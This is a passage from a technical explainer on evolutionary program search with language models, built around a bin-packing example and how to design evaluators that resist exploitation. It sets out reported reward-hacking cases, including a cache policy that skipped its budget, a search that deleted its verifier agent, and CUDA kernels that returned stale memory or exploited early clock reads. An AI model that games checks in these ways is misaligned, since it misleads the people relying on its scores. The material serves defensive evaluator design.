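# Overfitting and evaluator exploitation in evolutionary program search with language models

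## How language models and evolution search for programs

Evolutionary program search writes programs automatically. A large language model rewrites existing programs, code called the evaluator runs and scores each rewrite, and the high scorers become the starting points for further rewrites. Any program that the search proposes and the evaluator scores is a candidate. The candidate that the search returns, usually the highest scorer, is the evolved program.

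The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to grade. Google DeepMind researchers brought it to wide notice with a system named FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to construct larger cap sets (sets of vectors of which no three lie on a line) in eight dimensions than were previously known, and to write new rules for packing items into bins. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that FunSearch's successor, also named AlphaEvolve, found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres and a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to any cloud customer; an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement dates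 its general availability to July 2026.

This kind of search selects programs by score, so it can select a program for reasons that have little to do with the task. The program may exploit a gap in the scoring code or fit the few test cases used for scoring. Such a program fails in use, and its score does not reveal the problem beforehand.

### One turn of the loop

In FunSearch, for example, the user supplies an evaluator, a starting program (which may be trivial), and usually a skeleton, which is fixed code that encodes the known structure of the problem and calls one function. The language model rewrites only that function.

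To build a prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier programs from its store and labels the lower scorer `priority_v0` and the higher scorer `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the header of `priority_v2`, and the model writes the body. Showing the model two versions lets it identify what they share and extend it. An evaluator then runs the new program on a set of inputs with time and memory limits. FunSearch discards programs that exceed the limits or return invalid output. It combines each remaining program's scores across the inputs, for example by taking their mean, and stores the program with the result.

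The store consists of several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours FunSearch deletes all programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of these from the best program of a surviving island. Within an island it groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and it picks group *i* as the source of a parent with probability

`P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)`

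Here `s_i` is the group's score, and the temperature `T` falls as the island fills, then resets to its starting value. A group that scores 2`T` higher than another is e² (about seven) times as likely to supply a parent. Within the selected group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

Islands and groups keep the population varied, while exponential weighting favours high scores. Neither distinguishes a score due to a better idea from one due to a fault in the evaluator. Once one candidate exploits a fault, the exploit tends to spread, because the candidate appears in later prompts as an example of good work and the model writes more programs like it. Nobody reads the programs during the search, either. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the model for their results, typically with 15 processes generating programs and 150 scoring them.

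### What differs from system to system

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the evolved part small but has the model work on English descriptions as well as code. Each member of the population is a heuristic, a fast rule that gives good but not guaranteed best answers. It is stored as a few sentences of English, called a thought, and a Python function that implements the thought. The system uses five fixed prompts to generate new heuristics. Two are for exploration. One asks for a heuristic as unlike its parents as possible, and the other asks for one that keeps the idea the parents share and adds something new. The remaining three ask the model to improve a single parent, change its parameters, or remove its redundant parts.

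In the bin-packing experiment, the population holds 20 heuristics, and each of the five prompts runs 20 times per generation, so 20 generations take 2,000 model calls. The best 20 of the old and new heuristics survive each generation. Parents are drawn from the whole population with probability proportional to 1/(*r* + 20), where *r* is the rank, so the best heuristic is only about twice as likely as the worst to become a parent. Selection therefore happens mainly when the population is cut back to 20. Evolving the thoughts along with the code seems to help. Over three runs, this used an average of 0.66% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.57% for evolving code alone.

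AlphaEvolve can evolve an entire file. The user puts marker comments around the blocks that the model may change, and the model replies with edits that each give a passage to find and its replacement. For short code, it can rewrite the whole block instead. Prompts can include instructions, equations, research papers, and the output and scores of earlier programs. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch evolves 10 to 20 lines of Python using millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines in any language using thousands. Evaluating a program may take hours in AlphaEvolve, while FunSearch required evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. To save computing time, the user can arrange tests in order of difficulty so that only candidates that do well on the early ones go on to the rest.

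The evaluator has to check more when the model writes a whole program instead of a single function. In FunSearch's bin-packing problem, the evolved function only returns numbers, and the skeleton puts each item into a bin with enough room, so no evolved function can overfill a bin or lose an item. If the model writes all the packing code, both errors are possible, and the evaluator has to test for them.

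*OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source version of AlphaEvolve four days after the date on the AlphaEvolve paper. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried OpenEvolve and two other open systems on ten problems from computer-systems research, such as cloud scheduling and load balancing. Each run of 100 iterations took hours and cost at most 30 dollars. They also note that OpenEvolve has no correctness gate, whereas ShinkaEvolve, another of the three, lets only correct programs take part in further evolution. In OpenEvolve, a wrong program with a high score can therefore become a parent, unless the user's evaluator gives wrong programs low scores.

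Someone has to define correctness before a correctness gate can check for it. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the customer supplies working code and a set of metrics to improve. The amount of work this takes depends on the field. Mathematics has exact definitions, and in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually needed at most a few hours to set up each of the 67 problems on which they tried AlphaEvolve. By contrast, the subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

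### Online bin packing, the running example

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Cutting material to length and assigning jobs to machines in a computing cluster are examples. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the program must permanently place each one before seeing the next. An instance is one list of items. Selection instances are the ones used to score candidates and decide which survive.

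Two simple rules serve as baselines, the existing programs that an evolved one has to beat. As defined in *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), First-Fit keeps all bins open and puts each item into the earliest-opened one with room, while Best-Fit puts each item into the fullest bin with room. Both open a new bin when the item fits in no open bin.

This example uses bins of capacity 150 and the list 80, 90, 60, 70, 100, 50. The table shows each rule's choice and the free space then left in bins 1, 2, 3 and so on.

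| Item | First-Fit | Free space | Best-Fit | Free space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | bin 1 | 70 | bin 1 | 70 |
| 90 | bin 2 | 70, 60 | bin 2 | 70, 60 |
| 60 | bin 1 | 10, 60 | bin 2 | 70, 0 |
| 70 | bin 3 | 10, 60, 80 | bin 1 | 0, 0 |
| 100 | bin 4 | 10, 60, 80, 50 | bin 3 | 0, 0, 50 |
| 50 | bin 2 | 10, 10, 80, 50 | bin 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

First-Fit uses four bins and Best-Fit uses three, which is the minimum because the items add up to 450. The rules first differ at the third item. First-Fit puts the 60 in bin 1, leaving a gap of 10, so the next item, 70, doesn't fit in any open bin.

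An evolved heuristic serves as the scoring function in the same procedure. For each arriving item, the skeleton passes the function the item's size and the free space in every bin that could take it, including empty ones. The function returns one score per bin, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if several tie. FunSearch started from Best-Fit written as a function of this kind, which scores each bin as the item's size minus the free space, so the tightest fit scores highest.

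*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyzes one of the resulting functions, labeled c12. FunSearch evolved it on 20 lists of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly between 20 and 100, for bins of capacity 150. The function uses a chain of conditions to score each bin by the gap that would remain after placing the item. Gaps of up to 2, 3, 5 and 7 score 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Gaps above 7 and up to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and larger gaps score 0.99. An empty bin is always available and scores 0.99, so c12 never places an item where it would leave a gap above 7 and up to 21.

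At the earlier point where bin 1 has 70 free and bin 2 has 60, if the next item is a 45, Best-Fit puts it in bin 2, leaving 15. The function c12 scores bin 2 at 0.97 and bin 1 at 0.99, so it places the item in bin 1, leaving 25. This is reasonable because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 can never be filled, while a gap of 25 may still hold another item.

### Three different failures

The same six items, and the same evolved function, are enough to show three ways in which a high score can mislead.

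**Evaluator exploitation**, also known as reward hacking, means raising a score through a flaw or omission in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Suppose that the model writes the whole packing program and the evaluator only counts the bins in the answer. One candidate follows Best-Fit but throws away any item that would require a third bin. On the list above, it discards the 100 and the 50 and reports two bins. The evaluator ranks it first because two is fewer bins than Best-Fit uses, though no program could fit all the items into two bins. Real cases are often less blatant. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited, among other things, evaluators that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Some of the speed-ups reported in 2025 for the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing graphics-processor code,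 came from a flaw in its scoring code.

**Overfitting** means doing better on the selection instances than on fresh instances from the same source because the search fitted peculiarities of the selection instances. Suppose the list above is the only selection instance, and a candidate follows First-Fit except that it never puts an item of size 60 into bin 1. The 60 then fills bin 2, the 70 fills bin 1, and the candidate uses three bins instead of plain First-Fit's four. A random generator would be just as likely to produce the same list with its first two items swapped, so that it begins 90, 80. On that list, the candidate puts the 60 into bin 2, leaving a gap of 10, and the 70 has to open a third bin. The candidate now uses four bins, while plain First-Fit uses three. The exception improved the original result only because it fitted the order of two items in that list.

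Published searches do not always use many test lists. Liu and colleagues scored every candidate program on the same five lists of 5,000 items each. Long lists leave less room than short ones for a program to score well by accident, but with thousands of candidates scored on the same lists, there are still many chances for it to happen.

**Failure under distribution shift** arises when the kind of input changes between selection and use. For example, c12's preference for gaps above 21 is sound for the lists on which FunSearch evolved it, but it works poorly on 600 items of size 10. The function puts twelve items into a bin, leaving 30 units. A thirteenth would leave a gap of 20, which scores 0.98, so c12 opens a new bin, which scores 0.99, and adds nothing more to the old one. It uses 50 bins, whereas Best-Fit puts fifteen items into each bin and needs 40.

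Whether this last behaviour is a defect depends on the items the program will be given. It does no harm if a user's items are never smaller than 20. Discarding items, as the other program does, is a defect for every user.

Each failure needs a different remedy because it passes the tests that catch the others. The program that discards items does so on every list, so adding lists would not remove its lead. It can be stopped by an output check, a test in the evaluator that an answer obeys a stated requirement, here that each item appears in exactly one bin. The exception for items of size 60 passes that check because its packings are valid on every list. Fresh lists from the same generator expose it, and using more lists for selection makes it less likely to win, since a quirk of one list then affects the average less. Fresh lists from that generator do not expose c12's failure, because none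 of them contains an item smaller than 20. Testing how c12 handles small items requires a different kind of list. Adding more test cases of the familiar kind therefore fixes overfitting but leaves the other two failures in place.

### Older cases, and what a language model adds

Programs exploited their evaluators before language models existed. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, generated heuristics and rated each one's worth, partly by the discoveries to which it had contributed. Lenat found that one heuristic had risen almost to the top of the scale by adding its own name to the credits of valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues collected similar anecdotes from research on digital evolution, which had circulated mostly by word of mouth. In one, a system for repairing faulty programs was given a sorting routine and a test of whether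 the output was in order. The repaired routine returned an empty list, which always counts as sorted. In a sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 cases from machine learning and argue that large general-purpose models have not removed such failures and can even "supercharge" them.

Two differences from older methods make that plausible for program search. The first is the size of a single step. In genetic programming, which evolves programs without a language model, a designer specifies the permitted mutations by hand, and the search applies them largely at random. A change that improves the score only when several parts of the program change together is then hard to find, because the half-finished versions score no better or do not run. A language model can make the whole change at once. While AlphaEvolve was searching for faster matrix multiplication, its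 edits changed the optimiser, the initial values, the loss function and the range of settings to try, and the pieces worked together after 15 successive rewrites. A language model can exploit an evaluator in the same way, even when the exploit takes several coordinated lines of code.

The second difference is prior knowledge. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that a model trained on vast amounts of human code has learned common patterns and routines, and so makes better suggestions than random mutation does. That code includes test suites and scoring scripts, so the model has probably also learned how people usually write evaluators, though this is an inference, not a measured result. For example, evaluators often count the elements of a returned list, compare numbers within a tolerance, or read a clock before and after a call. A random mutation can exploit a weakness in these methods only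 by luck, whereas a model may write code that exploits it even if the prompt never shows the evaluator. This may have mattered little in 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that their model used hardly any context about the problem, and their results did not depend much on which model they chose. AlphaEvolve, however, does better with stronger models, and its prompts contain far more context.

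Human-like code should be easier to inspect, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues count this among the advantages of their method. A reader can find c12's rule about gaps by studying its conditions for a few minutes. A second FunSearch heuristic, c14, is only a few lines long, but Herrmann and Pallez worked out what it does only by running it, item by item, alongside a simple rule that always picks the emptiest bin. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it, and the threshold of about 20 that governs its behaviour does not appear in the code.

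## Writing down everything a valid answer must satisfy

The bin-packing program that throws items away exploits a rule that the evaluator's author assumed but did not write down, that every item must be packed. The program returns an ordinary answer and does not alter the evaluator. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a study of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, separates models that interfere with their tests, for example by overwriting them, from models that exploit an assumption the checking program leaves implicit. Locking the scoring code prevents interference, but it does not add a missing rule.

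### A cache that never shrank

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) so that it does not have to recompute them for each token it generates. For long prompts this store, the KV cache, can take more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy shrinks the cache by choosing which tokens to keep. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies, scoring each candidate by how well a model with the reduced cache did on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks such as finding a planted fact.

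A policy gives every token a score and returns the positions of the best `k`, where `k` is the budget. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a cache that must shrink by 88%, `k` is 491. The selection step originally read:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

In two of four runs of 500 iterations, a mutation shortened it to:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The NumPy function `argpartition` reorders positions so that those of the `k` highest scores come last, but it removes none. Given the scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 and `k` = 2, it returns all five positions, ending in 3 and 1 (counting from 0). The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only those two. Without the slice, the policy returned every position. The surrounding code did not check that the policy stayed within the budget, so it kept the whole cache.

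Both programs scored 95.6, against 95.7 for the model without compression. These scores were suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues inspected the policies and found that they kept every token. With the slice restored and the budget enforced, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-written policy in the comparison scored 70.6, so neither run had improved on existing methods.

A smaller violation would have been harder to notice. FRC, the policy Poudel and colleagues eventually proposed, scores 84.6 when it keeps 12% of the tokens and 94.0 when it keeps 25%. A program that kept twice its budget could therefore have gained about nine points and been mistaken for a real discovery. Counting the returned positions catches that program as easily as one that keeps every token.

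The slice also disappeared in a separate run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program scored 90.7 at 83% compression, close to FRC's 91.2. At iteration 1,264 a program that returned every position took the lead with 95.6. This time the mutation changed code that comments in the file marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce that restriction. Poudel and colleagues trace both exploits to the same missing check on the output. The search did not retain the valid program from iteration 1,073, which was the kind they were looking for.

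### Missing rules in other evaluators

Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in an evaluator for load balancers. Some language models split their layers into many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor holds each copy. Part of the score was the average number of tokens per processor divided by the maximum, which is 1 when the load is perfectly even. One evolved balancer scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

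In an invented example, four experts receive 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of work, and each has its own processor. The average load is 5 and the maximum is 10, so the balance is 0.5. If the balancer ignores the last three experts and copies the first onto all four processors, each processor handles 2.5 units and the balance is 1, but no processor can handle the tokens meant for the other three experts. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In another of their tasks, planning how to copy data between cloud regions, a program cut the cost by 90% because it didn't send some of the data.

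They also evolved a team of language-model agents that write software together. An automatic annotator counted the team's failures, including verification failures, and the score was 1/(1 + number of failures). The original team completed 40% of a set of programming tasks. Success rose to 47% when the search could change the agents' definitions and communication, and to 53% when it could add new ways of verifying work. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that verified the work, and success fell to 30%.

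A team without a verifier commits no verification errors. If a team makes one coordination error and two verification errors, it scores 1/4, and deleting the verifier raises the score to 1/2. A rule that every team must include a verifier would block this change, but a verifier that approves everything would satisfy the rule. It would be safer to test whether the finished programs work, which is what the verifier was there to ensure.

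### Deriving the checks

In all these cases, the score rose because the program left out part of the job. A designer can look for such gaps by asking what the user needs from the answer and then going through six properties. The table applies them to cache eviction and to a program that returns a complete bin packing.

| Property | Cache eviction | Bin packing |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A flat list of whole numbers | A list of bins, each a list of item positions |
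| Count | Exactly `k` positions | As many positions as there are items |
| Uniqueness | No position twice | No item twice |
| Range | Every position lies in the prompt | Every position refers to a real item |
| Conservation of inputs | Not required, since the policy exists to drop tokens | Every item is in some bin |
| Resource budget | The cache size, which `k` sets | Bin capacity and a time limit |

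Poudel and colleagues recommend checking such properties directly where the evaluator receives the answer, rather than relying on the final metric to reveal a violation. They now run their checks at every stage of evaluation, including the quick early tests, and classify an answer that fails them as invalid rather than low-quality.

A check that is too strict can also reject valid programs. Some eviction policies, including FRC, keep or drop tokens in blocks of 20. For a 4,096-token prompt at 88% compression, such a policy keeps about 480 tokens, so a rule requiring exactly 491 would reject it. For these policies, Poudel and colleagues instead require positions that are unique, in range and not empty, with the same number kept for every prompt in a batch. A list of all 4,096 positions also meets those conditions, so if the search can rewrite the code that selects blocks, the evaluator also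 needs an upper limit on the number of tokens kept, such as the budget rounded up to a whole block.

The designer can test the checks before the search starts by submitting deliberately wrong answers, such as an empty answer, the unchanged input, or an answer with one element repeated or missing. The checks should reject all of these and accept the baseline. Submitting a one-line policy that keeps every token would have exposed the gap in the cache evaluator before the first run.

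### The checks for a bin-packing evaluator

If the model writes only the function that scores the bins, and fixed code does the packing, the evaluator only has to check that the function returns one score per bin and that every score is an ordinary number. The second condition is easy to forget. NumPy's `argmax`, which picks the bin with the highest score, treats "not a number" as the largest value, so a function that divides zero by zero for some bin puts the item in that bin.

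If the model writes the whole packing program, the evaluator has to check the finished packing. In the function below, `packing` is a list of bins, and each bin is a list of its items' positions in the original list.

```python
from math import ceil

def find_fault(packing, sizes, capacity=150):
    n = len(sizes)
    if type(packing) is not list or any(type(b) is not list for b in packing):
        return "shape: not a list of bins"
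    placed = [i for b in packing for i in b]
    if any(type(i) is not int for i in placed):
        return "shape: a position is not a whole number"
    if any(i < 0 or i >= n for i in placed):
        return "range: no such item"
    if len(placed) != n:
        return "count: wrong number of items"
    if len(set(placed)) != n:
        return "uniqueness: an item appears twice"
    if any(sum(sizes[i] for i in b) > capacity for b in packing):
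        return "budget: a bin is overfull"
    if len(packing) < ceil(sum(sizes) / capacity):
        return "alarm: fewer bins than the items need"
    return None
```

On the list 80, 90, 60, 70, 100, 50, the program that discards items returns `[[0, 3], [1, 2]]`, which fails the count check because it has four positions instead of six. Conservation needs no separate check, because `n` different positions between 0 and `n` − 1 must include every item.

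The program returns positions, and the evaluator looks up the sizes in its own copy of the list. If the program returned sizes, it could report the 100 as a 10. The range check matters because Python reads position −1 as the last item. Without that check, a program could list the 50 twice, as positions 5 and −1, leave out the 100, and still pass the count and uniqueness tests. The final test can't fail if the others are correct, so a failure there points to a mistake in the checks. The evaluator counts the bins itself and enforces the time limit from outside the program.

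These checks cannot show that the program packed the items online, placing each one before it saw the next. A program that receives the whole list can sort it first. When the six items are sorted from largest to smallest, First-Fit puts 100 with 50, 90 with 60, and 80 with 70. This takes three bins, one fewer than First-Fit needs in the original order. The packing is valid, and nothing in it shows that the program looked ahead. To enforce online packing, the evaluator has to give the program one item at a time and record each placement before revealing the next item.

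### Rejecting invalid answers or penalising them

When a candidate fails a check, the evaluator can reject it or lower its score. AlphaEvolve users have to make this choice themselves because they supply the evaluator and run it on their own machines (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). Google's documentation contains arguments for both options.

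Penalties are meant to guide the search. If every invalid program gets the same result, the search cannot favor those that are nearly valid. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends graded penalties even for hard requirements. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores a program that returns no score. Cheng and colleagues also advise against giving invalid programs zero, and they have some evidence that failed programs contain useful ideas. When they let OpenEvolve repair failures, one program for reordering database tables went from exceeding a 600-second limit to running in 2.6 seconds, and it became the best program in its run. This supports their advice only indirectly, because the improvement came from repair rather than from a penalty.

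Rejecting incorrect programs may not hurt the search much. ShinkaEvolve, which breeds only from correct programs, produced the best result in 8 of Cheng and colleagues' 20 comparisons, and OpenEvolve, which has no such restriction, did so in 9. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differ in other ways.

The danger of a penalty is that breaking the rule may still pay. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of this for objectives of the form

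`objective = score − w × violation`

Suppose the score for the six-item list is minus the number of bins, minus `w` for each missing item. A complete packing in three bins scores −3. A packing that leaves out the 100 and the 50 uses two bins and scores −2 − 2`w`. At `w` = 0.3 the incomplete packing scores higher, at −2.6. At `w` = 0.5 the two tie, and above 0.5 leaving items out lowers the score.

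That threshold holds only for this list. Three items of size 100 need three bins, and leaving one out saves a whole bin, so it pays until `w` reaches 1. A weight of 0.6 would be safe on the six-item list and unsafe on this one. No list requires a weight above 1, because a program can always give a missing item a bin of its own at the cost of one more bin. In general the weight has to satisfy

`w > largest value of (score gained by breaking the rule / size of the violation)`

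Few tasks allow such a neat bound, and the largest ratio of gain to violation need not come from the largest violation. Suppose the cache evaluator deducted 0.2 points for each percentage point of tokens kept above the 12% budget. On FRC's results, keeping every token would then score 95.7 − 17.6 = 78.1, well below the 84.6 scored within the budget, but keeping 25% would score 94.0 − 2.6 = 91.4. The penalty would have to exceed 0.72 points per percentage point for keeping 25% to score lower than staying within the budget.

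When solutions break a rule, Google Cloud advises raising the penalty weight substantially. If they still break it, Google Cloud advises stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid regardless of score. That statement may change what the model proposes, but it doesn't change how the evaluator ranks proposals, so the evaluator has to enforce any rule that is absolute.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* takes that stricter view and recommends correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast or resource-efficient it is. It calls this the "primary defense" against gaming. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a way to combine a hard gate with graded penalties, although the two seem to conflict. Code that does not parse or that breaks security rules gets a flat penalty,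 such as minus one trillion. Code that runs but fails functional tests gets a penalty that depends on how many it fails. Only code that passes them all goes on to the performance tests. An invalid program can therefore improve its score by coming closer to validity but not by performing better, and breaking a rule gives no advantage as long as every penalty score is below every valid score.

For the six-item list, a valid packing without empty bins scores between −6 and −3. The evaluator could score an incomplete packing as −10 minus the number of missing items. The program that drops two items then scores −12 and a program that drops one scores −11, so both rank below the worst valid packing.

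This arrangement can fail if penalties are averaged away or set too large. If a candidate scores −12 on one list where it could have scored −3, and the evaluator takes the mean over 20 lists, the violation lowers its average by only 0.45 bins, which good results elsewhere could offset. The evaluator should therefore treat a candidate as invalid if it breaks a rule on any list. Under FunSearch's exponential selection, a program that scores 10,000 below the rest has practically no chance of becoming a parent, so differences between penalties of that size don't guide the search. A huge flat penalty therefore amounts to rejection, and graded penalties should be set just below the worst valid score. Most searches start from a working program, so outright rejection is a sensible default. Graded penalties are worth the extra work when valid candidates are rare.

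### Weighted sums of several goals

The arithmetic of penalties also applies when every term in the score is a legitimate goal. Cheng and colleagues scored their load balancers by the plain average of load evenness and a rescaled measure of how quickly the balancer ran. They report struggling to decide how much each should count.

Suppose the current balancer has a balance of 0.66 and a speed term of 0.5, for an average of 0.58. A balancer that leaves every expert where it is does almost no work, so its speed term is close to 1. Even if its balance is only 0.3, it scores higher, with an average of about 0.65. It also passes the check that every expert has a copy. Google Cloud calls this pattern "greedy reward hacking", in which the search improves one term that is easy to raise but not the others. It recommends lowering the weight of that term, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate.

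A designer can anticipate part of the problem by calculating how much of one goal the score will trade for another. For reordering database tables, Cheng and colleagues used

`score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + running time)`

where the hit rate measures how much of each prompt the language model can reuse from its cache. The speed term can never exceed 0.05, so no gain in speed can make up for losing more than about 5.3 percentage points of hit rate (0.05/0.95). The user can judge whether that exchange is acceptable before the search begins.

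The scale of each term matters as much as its weight. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* notes that a term with no upper limit will dominate one confined between 0 and 1, and recommends dividing each metric by its value for the starting program so that they all begin at 1. Some terms can still grow much more than others. Cheng and colleagues' best balancer took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a reference version. If the score measured speed as old time divided by new time, that term would rise from 1 to about 13, while balance could rise from 1 to at most about 1.5. If the score instead subtracted the ratio of new time to old time, a speed-up could add at most 1.

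Where one goal should always come first, the others can serve as tie-breakers. Google Cloud's example is a program that plays matches, with the score

`matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)`

The fraction is never more than 1, so when `w` is below 1, no number of points can outweigh a win. The points still help the search distinguish between programs that win equally often.

A minimum requirement protects a metric more firmly than a weight does. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* suggests turning one goal into a constraint, for example by maximising the share of products in stock while giving a large negative score to any plan that exceeds the inventory budget. A load-balancing evaluator could require a balance of at least 0.66 and then reward speed alone, so the balancer that does nothing would fail. Repeating the search with different minimums shows how much each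 level of balance reduces speed. AlphaEvolve can also keep the metrics separate and retain the best program on each, along with the programs that no other program beats on all of them. Google Cloud advises using three to five metrics for this, because with many more, almost every program is ahead on something and the search focuses on trivial or noisy differences.

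## Keeping the program away from the code that scores it

The function `find_fault` works only if the evaluator keeps its own copy of the item sizes. Python passes a function the original list, not a copy, so an evaluator can easily give a packing program the same list it will later use for checking. Given the sizes 80, 90, 60, 70, 100 and 50, the program could set all six to 0 and return one bin containing every item. Each position appears once, the bin's contents add up to 0, and the smallest possible number of bins is now 0 as well. The packing passes every check and scores one bin because the program changed the data the checks use, not because a rule is missing.

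Passing a copy prevents this trick. But a program that runs in the same process as the evaluator shares its memory, and may still reach the evaluator's variables, its clock, or the answer it uses for comparison. Searches for faster code are especially vulnerable, because the evaluator has to measure the candidate while it runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) and are written here in Nvidia's CUDA platform. Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into a kernel, and the system then searches for faster versions. Its evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times both. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast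 as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

*The AI CUDA Engineer*, the company's technical report (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a much smaller median speed-up of 1.34 times over the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public collection of PyTorch operations. The large figures came from a few tasks. One kernel, which applies a three-dimensional convolution, normalises the result and takes the mean, ran 112 times as fast as PyTorch after translation, before any evolution.

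Outside users soon tested the published kernels, and one found that a kernel with a supposed 150-fold speed-up was three times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to find the cause, a memory-handling flaw in the evaluator that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

When a program frees a block of GPU memory, the contents usually stay there until something overwrites them. If the evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, the right answer may remain in a freed block. A kernel that then requests an output array of the same size can receive that block and return it without writing anything, and the evaluator will accept the output as correct. Because this kernel does no work, it is also very fast, so the search ranks it above every kernel that computes the answer.

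Sakana had already seen something similar. Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, reports that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Removing those results still left at least one exploit of that kind.

By 24 February the company had issued a statement admitting the memory exploit. It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and promised to revise the paper. The exploit occurred in "a number of cases" according to the statement, and in "a small percentage of cases" according to the amended report, which still lists speed-ups of 50 times and more. Even a small percentage can badly distort the reported speed-ups, because the search returns the fastest kernel for each task and the announcement quoted the largest of those results.

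*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and a single one of 120 raises an average over 200 tasks by about 0.6. The paper's stricter replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings and estimates its running time in more than one way. On this benchmark, the best kernels ran a network's forward pass, which computes its output, up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training.

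### Recurring patterns in KernelBench

KernelBench's maintainers revised it too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the exploits they had seen most often. In one, the kernel does nothing and returns memory that still holds the reference answer. In another, the model writes a real CUDA kernel, but the program never calls it and uses a simpler version or a standard library routine instead. Some programs omit the kernel and just call the library. These programs give correct answers and their timings may be accurate, so a user who only wants faster code might not mind, but they fail the benchmark's purpose of testing kernel writing.

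A program can appear faster than it is if the evaluator stops the clock too early. The CPU hands a job to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so an evaluator that reads the clock immediately afterwards measures only the time taken to launch the job. If a kernel takes 5 ms to run and 0.01 ms to launch, it appears 500 times as fast as it is. The measured time may be too short even if the evaluator waits for the GPU, because a GPU has several queues of work, called streams, and the evaluator may wait for a different stream from the one running the kernel.

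Timings can also be misleading without any exploit. On an H100, an Nvidia GPU for data centres, dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so launching the kernel could take longer than running it. If 0.010 ms of a 0.013 ms measurement is launch time, a kernel that computes twice as fast takes 0.0115 ms and appears only 13% faster. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the simpler tasks to run for 1 to 15 ms. The time for its test of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 ms.

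Other tasks had answers that hardly depended on the input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks for this and related faults. Some tasks averaged the data down to one number and then applied softmax, which turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The share of a single number is always 1, so a kernel could return 1 without computing anything. The convolution task with the 112-fold speed-up has the same weakness. It shifts the values so that their mean is 0 and later takes their mean, so with the default settings the result is 0 for every input, apart from rounding. A kernel that skipped the convolution would pass, which may explain why a first translation was so fast.

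A program that returns 0 for such a task is mathematically correct, so isolating it from the evaluator would change nothing. The designer has to find the fault in the task by running the reference program on varied inputs and checking that its outputs vary by much more than the error the evaluator tolerates. If the correct outputs are all around 0.003 and the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.01, a program that returns only zeros will pass.

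### A limit that no program can beat

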